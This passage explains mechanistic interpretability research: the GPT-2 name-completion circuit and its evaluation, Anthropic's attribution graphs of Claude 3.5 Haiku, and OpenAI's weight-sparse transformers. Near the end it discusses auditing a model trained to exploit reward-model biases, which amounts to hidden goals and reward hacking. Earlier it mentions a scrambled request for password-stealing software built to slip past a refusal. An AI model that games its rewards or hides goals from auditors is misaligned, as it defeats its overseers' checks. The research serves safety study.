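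GPT-2 small keeps a vector for each token in the text and updates it in 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, followed by a block of ordinary neurons. The neurons process one token at a time, so only the attention heads can move information between tokens. At each token, a head does three things:

1. It computes a query from the current token's vector, and a key and a value from the vector of every token so far.
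2. It compares the query with each key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. A token's weight is the attention it receives.
3. It averages the values using these weights and adds the result, after a further multiplication, to the current token's vector.

If a head at the final "to" gives most of its attention to "Mary", it can copy that name to the place where the model predicts the next token.

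### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues concluded that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. They attributed this to 26 of the 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Function assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the answer |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
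| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name (S stands for subject) |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same thing by way of the word after the first occurrence |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Pass information about each word to the next, for the induction heads |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

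Wang and colleagues found the heads with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on each sentence and on a second version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". They then reran the original sentence, replacing one head's output with its output from the second version. They passed this change directly to a chosen destination and held every other head at its original output. If the logit difference dropped, the head had been supplying the destination with useful information about the names.

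Wang and colleagues first traced paths to the final output. Replacing any of three heads in the last layers lowered the logit difference sharply, and replacing either of two others raised it. The first three attend mostly to "Mary". To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, they ran names through each head's weights as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two heads with the opposite effect, called negative name movers, passed a reversed version of this test. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

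Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend, and found four. When they replaced all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The output of these S-inhibition heads could indicate which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To separate the two possibilities, the researchers took the four heads' outputs from sentences in which they had changed the names, the positions or both.

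| Information from the S-inhibition heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Right position, right name | 3.55 |
| Right position, random name | 2.45 |
| Wrong position, right name | −0.99 |
| Wrong position, wrong name | −3.16 |

The position matters more. With both wrong, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

One step further back in the circuit, the researchers found the heads that detect the repetition. They tested several of these on random tokens repeated in the same order, where a duplicate token head should attend to the earlier copy. Only two of the three duplicate token heads did. The researchers also lacked time for some checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads, so these labels have weaker support than "name mover".

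The explanation covers only attention heads. The blocks of neurons kept running in every test of the circuit, and nobody assigned them a function. Switching off any one block after the first does little harm, but switching off all eleven of these together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the model favours the wrong name. The circuit therefore depends on a large part of the network that the explanation omits.

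### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps what all these sentences share, such as their grammar, and removes information about which name occurs twice. F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit C when run this way, and F(M) is that of the whole model M.

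Faithfulness is the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. The circuit reached 87% of the model's score of 3.56, leaving a gap of 0.46. This measure compares two averages, so it differs from fidelity as defined for TREPAN's trees, which would count the sentences on which the circuit and the model agree.

A circuit can be faithful and still lack parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one of them reproduces the model's score perfectly. The omission appears only when the researcher removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, because the circuit then fails while the model carries on. Completeness therefore requires that

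|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

be small for every set K of parts in the circuit.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gap was small for ten random sets and for each of the seven groups. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing heads that made a large difference to the gap. The largest gap from these sets was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence. The sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing.

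They also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it failed the completeness tests with random sets and whole groups. In the search for the worst sets, it did about as badly as the full circuit. An analyst who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred the simpler circuit, even though it lacks half the heads.

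Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing irrelevant. For each head v, there must be some set K of other heads such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the model's score, but the test is lenient because the researchers choose K. One backup head passed only after they had removed all the name movers and negative heads, when removing it lowered the score from 0.45 to 0.41. The test is also lenient because a change in either direction counts. The third name mover passed because removing it after the other two raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

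### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads had started to copy the name. The researchers selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Four of the eight normally act much like weak name movers, two attend equally to both names, and the remaining two favour the repeated one. One of the negative name movers also reversed its effect and began to raise the right name's score.

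Ablation measures a part's contribution minus any compensation by other parts. If a head adds 2.0 points and its backups restore 1.8 when it is removed, ablation shows an effect of 0.2. Path patching avoids this by holding the other heads at their original outputs, so they can't compensate.

Which figure an analyst needs depends on the question. In a function failure analysis, the analyst wants to know what happens if the name movers stop working. "Almost nothing" is the correct answer for these sentences, but it is badly wrong as a description of what the name movers normally do.

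Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports it in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary training text as well as on special sentences. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes later parts of the network overcorrected, in which case ablation would suggest that a helpful head had been harmful.

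Rushing and Nanda identify two causes of this compensation. Before computing its scores, the model rescales the final vector to a standard size, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. Some neurons normally cancel part of a head's output, and they cancel less once the head is removed. Neither cause requires a dedicated backup part, so an analyst who finds no such part still can't rule out compensation.

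### How the score depends on the ablation

The figure of 87% is less firm than it looks. An appendix table in the original paper seems to imply a score of 2.62 for the same circuit, which would be 74% of the model's. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that reasonable changes to the method can move the result much further, from below 0% to above 100%. They varied three choices:

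- The researcher can replace a head's whole output or only the connections that are not in the circuit. Replacing connections gave higher scores.
- The replacement can be an average over many sentences or the activation from a single other sentence. Averages gave higher scores.
- The circuit can include a head at every token or only at the tokens where it is supposed to act. Keeping heads only at the specified tokens and ablating them elsewhere would be the stricter reading of the circuit, yet scores were lower when the researchers ignored token positions and ablated at every token.

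Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular tokens. Testing exactly that description gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two used the same method, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

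The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 89%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, so a sentence where the circuit's logit difference is above the model's can offset one where it is below. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between sentences. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single sentences.

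### Other sentence forms

If the three-step account is right, the model should have trouble choosing a name when both names occur twice, because discarding repeated names leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary was tired", between the two mentions of John. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. Adding a third "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. The researchers had used the circuit to find a real weakness, though they concede that someone could have found it without the circuit.

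The three steps don't explain why the model was still right about three-quarters of the time. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the original circuit on similar sentences, using 200 prompts of each kind.

| Names in the sentence | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
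|---|---|---|---|
| John twice, Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| John twice, Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| John twice, Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit does well on sentences that its supposed algorithm can't solve, because the ablation hides the repetition of "Mary". In the circuit, only the second "John" has a route into the heads that detect repetition. The test replaces the routes from all other tokens with averages, so those heads can detect only that "John" is a duplicate, which is always the right name to suppress. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads attends to both the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John". A score well above 100% is therefore a sign that the circuit lacks something the model uses, even though the circuit gives better answers.

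Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits for the two harder kinds of sentence. Both circuits contained every head from the original and added connections from the extra names. Their connections overlapped with the original's by 92% and 85%. The list of heads therefore generalized better than the three-step description of what they do, which fits only the sentences used to derive it.

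### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six published circuits:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the inputs, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score.
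- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers have added to it.

The name-completion circuit failed all three tests. The failure on independence supports the earlier finding that the circuit is incomplete, because the rest of the model still holds information about the task. The failure on minimality shows that the circuit also contains unnecessary connections, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of them with little effect on faithfulness. The failure on equivalence is less informative, because the test counts how often the circuit or the model scores higher and ignores the margin. A circuit that always scored slightly below the model would therefore fail.

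Of the other three circuits found in trained models, two came from toy models, and of these one passed two tests and the other passed only minimality. The third circuit failed all three tests. People had deliberately built the last two of the six circuits into a network, and these passed all three tests. Passing equivalence or independence means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

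In an easier test, the name-completion circuit was more faithful than most random circuits, even random ones with 90% of the model's connections, so Wang and colleagues had clearly found something real. A test that measured the harm from removing the circuit was harder to interpret, because replacing the whole model's activations did less harm than replacing only the circuit's. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm done by removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

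### Benchmarks and models with a known circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit of a trained model, so a proposed circuit can't be checked against it. Tracr, a program from DeepMind, avoids this problem by compiling a short program into the weights of a small transformer. Miller and colleagues found that even in these models, the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. One compiled model calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. A connection in it carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and by this test the connection isn't part of the circuit. It does count as part of the circuit if the activation is replaced with zero, because that removes the position information and breaks the model. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make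 mistakes on such models, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined it with the same ablation that the methods used.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It has four tasks: name completion, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For each method, the benchmark measures circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The score of a circuit C is

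f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. This has the same form as the share of lost accuracy that handwritten curve detectors recover.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals, so they split it into two measures. The first is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, which is larger when circuits do the task well. The second is the area between that curve and the line f = 1, which is smaller when circuits behave like the model. A circuit at 259%, like Nainani and colleagues' last case, would score very well on the first and poorly on the second. A safety analyst needs the second, because it also gets worse when a circuit leaves out parts that make the model perform worse.

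The benchmark also includes a model that its designers trained to complete names using a known circuit. For this model, they could check directly how well each method ranks the true connections above the others.

Attribution methods and mask optimisation were the best at finding circuits. Attribution methods use the model's gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to small changes, to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. Mask optimisation learns which connections it can replace without changing the result. A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a particular variable, such as a digit that the model carries in a sum. A method that learns from labelled examples did best on this test. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons, although in InceptionV1 they had revealed curve detectors that experts had missed.

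*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition that used the same benchmark. Entrants found better circuits when they combined several methods and discarded components whose effect was unstable, and non-linear methods improved the search for variables. These improvements are on the benchmark's own measures, so they depend on the type of ablation it uses.

The name-completion circuit is a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research because it is so well known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the circuit by GPT-5 that lists "canonical heads" from published work. The account credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. An agent that can recall the circuit, even imperfectly, doesn't have to find it in the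 network. Mueller and colleagues included tasks that few people had studied, to check that progress isn't limited to familiar examples.

### Same answers, different circuits

A circuit found in one network may not describe another that gives the same answers. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines name completion in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting weights. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The researchers replaced the outputs of some heads with those from another sentence and checked whether the model then gave that sentence's answer. They tried all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads in each model.

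GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer across, while each of the other five models needed two. With a stricter 95% threshold for success, those five also differed from one another. In one model, the number rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training. These numbers are far below 26 because the experiment counts only the heads that carry the answer, not everything that helps produce it. An analyst who retrains a network therefore can't assume that the old circuit still applies, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

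Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a given network. They trained networks so small that a program could list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, then for ways to read each neuron in them as a logic gate. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations. In a separate search, they started from two candidate formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they replaced a neuron's activation with one from another input and checked that the output changed as the formula predicted.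 They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

When the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation of the first kind. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the count, up to about four functions, probably because it left fewer neurons idle.

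### What the counts mean

Many of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list 24 readings of one circuit in a similar network. The last two neurons before the output, P and Q, have the same meanings in the first two readings. P is on when the inputs are equal, and Q is on unless both inputs are 1.

| Input a | Input b | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
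| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One reading describes the output as "not P" and the other as "Q and not P". They differ only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. An analyst could force both neurons to 0 and check the output. This stricter test would reject one of the readings, and it matters for safety because a fault could produce a combination of values that normal inputs never do.

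Other differences are only in wording. Two of the formulas that match this network, "a or b, but not both" and "neither both nor neither", are logically the same and use the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged. But some differences are real. Two separate neurons can each serve as "a or b", and the tests give no reason to prefer one over the other.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies to their own result, including that several descriptions can be valid at once if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make identical predictions. The two neurons for "a or b" fit this view, since an analyst can record that the network holds the value in two places. The reply is less convincing if the analyst wants to know what happens when one of those neurons fails, because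 a description that mentions only the other neuron does not cover that failure.

Another reply is to tighten the criteria. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right outputs by itself, so the 85 circuits did not have to meet Wang and colleagues' standards of completeness and minimality. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify by experiment each part it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and because one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an otherwise good explanation.

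The networks were also tiny, and larger ones trained on varied data may behave differently. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but want evidence for it. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

He and colleagues offer a way to make claims that don't depend on a unique explanation. "At most three heads are enough to carry the answer" can be true even if several sets of three would do. They show that the number of interventions needed to establish such a claim, with a probability of error of at most α, averages at least

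ln(1/α) / D,

where D is the average evidence per intervention against the most similar network for which the claim is false. For α = 0.05 the numerator is about 3, so if D is 0.01, the experiment needs at least 300 interventions on average. If D is zero, no number of interventions will do. This happens when someone uses only inputs and outputs to distinguish two networks that compute the same function. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues established 220 of the 223 circuit claims they tested.

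## Attribution graphs of how Claude models reach an answer

An attribution graph describes how a model produces one token in response to one prompt, whereas the GPT-2 circuit describes how a model handles many sentences of one form. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published two papers about attribution graphs in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method and tests it, mainly on a research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

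The nodes in these graphs belong to a second network that imitates the model. They are not the model's own neurons, most of which respond to several unrelated things. The method therefore combines a surrogate with a circuit.

### Training a substitute for the neurons

Wang and colleagues explained attention heads in GPT-2 and left the blocks of neurons alone. Ameisen and colleagues start with those blocks and replace them with a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose units they call features. Training has four steps:

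1. Run the original model on a large amount of text and record the input and output of each block of neurons.
2. Give each layer a large set of features. A feature works like a neuron that takes the model's vector at that layer as its input and is active only above a threshold.
3. Let every active feature contribute to the estimated output of the block in its own layer and in all later layers.
4. Adjust the weights to minimise

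Σ |ŷ − y|² + λS,

where y is a block's true output, ŷ is the estimate, and the sum runs over all layers. S is a penalty for active features. Each feature's share of S levels off as its activation grows, so S works roughly like a count. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the training gives up to keep that count low. With few features active at once, each is more likely to stand for something a person can recognise.

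| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest substitute | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When the substitute replaced the neurons in every block of the 18-layer model at once, its most likely next token matched the original model's in only 50% of test cases. These cases were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. Even so, an analyst could not rely on the substitute alone when its top prediction differs from the model's that often.

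### Drawing and pruning the graph

The researchers therefore build a corrected version of the substitute for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and, at every layer and token, add an error node that supplies whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) at their values in the original run.

The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt no matter how bad the features are, so the match is no evidence that the features work the way the neurons do. Suppose a block outputs 5 and the features account for 3.8, so the error node supplies 1.2. A different input might lower the true output to 2 and the features' estimate to 3. With the error node still at 1.2, the corrected version would give 4.2 instead of 2.

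The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likely output tokens. The value of an edge is the earlier node's activation times the weight between the two nodes, the same measure of contribution as in the curve detector study. The attention patterns and a scaling step that would otherwise vary are fixed, so a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, a feature that receives 1.5 from one feature, −0.4 from another and 0.9 from an error node has a total input of 2.0.

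Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the edges and rescales the edges entering each node so that they add up to 100%. The three edges in the example become 54%, 14% and 32%. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

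Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on a graph of how the 18-layer model completes the acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group". Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, as opposed to errors and pruned nodes. (It involves no ablation, unlike the completeness test for the GPT-2 circuit.)

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
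|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in 27 nodes fairly quickly, but by this measure they leave out 42% of the input.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out the state first and then the capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin during training.

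To interpret the graph, Lindsey and colleagues looked at the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes, then combined features with similar roles into named groups. Their "Texas" group includes a feature for law and government in Texas, because only the state matters for this prompt. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group named "say a capital". Both groups activate "say Austin", which raises the score of the right answer. "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut.

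These findings describe the substitute model, so the researchers had to test them on the original. They set the activations in one group to a negative multiple of their normal value, inserted the changed outputs into the original model and let its later layers run. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

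Next, the researchers drew a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a "California" group. When they inhibited "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California" instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing result, since a direct association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced the capital of California. Swaps to places outside the United States sometimes required a stronger intervention.

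Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups and names before they measured the effects, which makes the tests fairer. But within the layers where the researchers apply the change, one feature's direct effect on another is guaranteed to match the graph, because both calculations use the same fixed weights. The effect on the model's answer is better evidence, although the researchers often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, and in the methods paper they usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect. The interventions show that a "Texas" step can control the answer, but they don't measure how much the model normally relies on that step and how much on the shortcut.

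In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. Each feature's influence on later features, as estimated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating it. One layer after a change, the substitute and the original responded in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers. An account with many steps is therefore less reliable than one with two.

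### Checking names against sums

People name the features, as they did the curve detectors, but for arithmetic they can check those names unusually well. Ameisen and colleagues plotted how features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could see exactly what each feature did on this task.

The plots showed many mistakes in feature names that were based on ordinary text. The researchers had thought that one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, so a sum such as 7 + 8 would not activate it. They expect worse mistakes with features related to refusing requests, where nobody can list every possible input.

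For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one route that estimates the size of the answer and another that finds its last digit. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digit now came from 9 + 9. Inhibiting the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The two routes are well supported, since inhibiting one left the other mostly intact, but the graph's details are not yet accurate enough to predict every wrong answer.

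The name given to a group of features can also be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single "say during" feature that was active on all twelve. A group named "say during" may therefore contain different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether an account of one prompt applies to another.

### What the graphs leave out

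Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the published accounts cover only a small fraction of what the model does. They chose the published examples because the method worked on them, so these examples don't show how often it works.

The error nodes are one reason for the failures. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In one example, the 18-layer model completes a sentence about patent examiners with "telephone". In the unpruned graph for that completion, only 61% of the influence on the answer goes back to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% begins at error nodes.

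Attribution graphs can be much less informative for unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software in which the spelling and capitals were scrambled. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not determine what triggered the refusal. A safety analyst would especially want to understand prompts like this one, disguised to get past a safeguard.

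Attribution graphs also don't explain how the model decides where to attend, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. For example, when asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph correctly traces this answer to the letter B in the question, but it doesn't show why the model took the letter from that option, because the model made that choice through its attention patterns.

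Attribution graphs also omit inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, an analyst needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph doesn't show them. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about a famous person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin, which works once an analyst suspects what is missing.

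Finally, the substitute can reach an answer in fewer steps than the original model. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, a version with a separate substitute in each layer shows a path of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version merges them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides how "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model also relies on this reinforcement, the graph would not show a failure in one of the middle layers.

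### Gaps that later work narrowed

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) break down the score that determines how much an attention head attends to an earlier token. They write the vectors of the current and the earlier token as sums of features, so the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, plus terms for constants and errors. The pairs that contribute most to the score suggest why the head attended where it did.

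For the question about the war, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on option B. Moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. But Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other tokens. The new graphs also lack an advantage of the old ones, because edges that pass through blocks of neurons are no longer linear and may apply only to one prompt.

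In another case, the method corrected a guess about how the model judges whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads respond when the colour and the fruit match, and others when they don't. Replacing the yellow features that these heads receive with red ones turned the answer from "yes" to "no". The researchers found no clear sign that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question, as might be expected.

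Parts of an attention score can remain unexplained, and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a way to measure how large they are. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool for examining what an attention head does across many texts, which helps when an explanation is based on only one prompt.

Researchers outside Anthropic can also draw the graphs for models whose weights are public, using free software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Goodfire's independent test, *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, found that the method could recover interesting structure with limited human guidance. It also found hints that the substitute model divides the computation differently from the original.

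Naming and grouping still take a lot of work. Lindsey and colleagues say the overall picture in a successful graph is usually clear within one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of the grouping. But *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the graphs to a model that also takes images, still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

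### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided the substitute by training a model that is easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

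To find a circuit, the researchers chose a simple task with two possible answers and searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it well with everything else frozen at its average activation. Across 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

One task is to close quoted text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. At the end of the text, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only nine of them, so this circuit alone doesn't show what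 the other 32 do.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. By studying this circuit, the researchers found that the model can fail to close both brackets of a long nested list, because the average falls as the list grows. In a simplified version with a threshold of 0.15, a nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. At 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, and the model closes only one.

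Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The confirmed prediction is better evidence than a high faithfulness score because it concerned inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit, and it could easily have been wrong.

The readable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting text. A larger model can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Rudin's claim that readable models lose little accuracy was about structured data, and it clearly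 doesn't hold for this method.

They also chose the three circuits they explained because they looked simple, and spent about a day of one researcher's time on each. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the individual non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained, far more than in an ordinary model.

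To apply the idea to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest training a sparse model on a narrow but important set of situations, such as those involving deception, and using it in a safety case. So far they have shown only preliminary results on simple coding tasks, and, as with Anthropic's substitute, it would be unclear whether the sparse model works the way the original does.

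### How much a clean inspection is worth

Lindsey and colleagues tested their method on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such bias favoured chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup.

The graph included features for reward-model biases, and inhibiting them changed the answer from chocolate to "vegetables". To the researchers' surprise, these features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the biases were irrelevant. An auditor could look for other features that are always active in such conversations. However, the bias features contributed only weakly to the chocolate answer. General features about recipes contributed more strongly, so an auditor who removed the bias features could still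 miss part of the problem.

In this case the researchers knew there was something to find. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

Suppose an analyst believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. An inspection would reveal such a goal 30% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance becomes

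(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2%.

If the inspection revealed 95% of such goals, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. These detection rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for attribution graphs. If the inspection turns up a possible problem, the analyst can check it on the original model, as with a suspicious rule in a surrogate tree.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that such inspections could become a reliable safety test. He imagined a kind of brain scan that could reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, even in a model that behaves well in tests. His argument depends on future progress, and he set 2027 as the target for methods that detect most problems.

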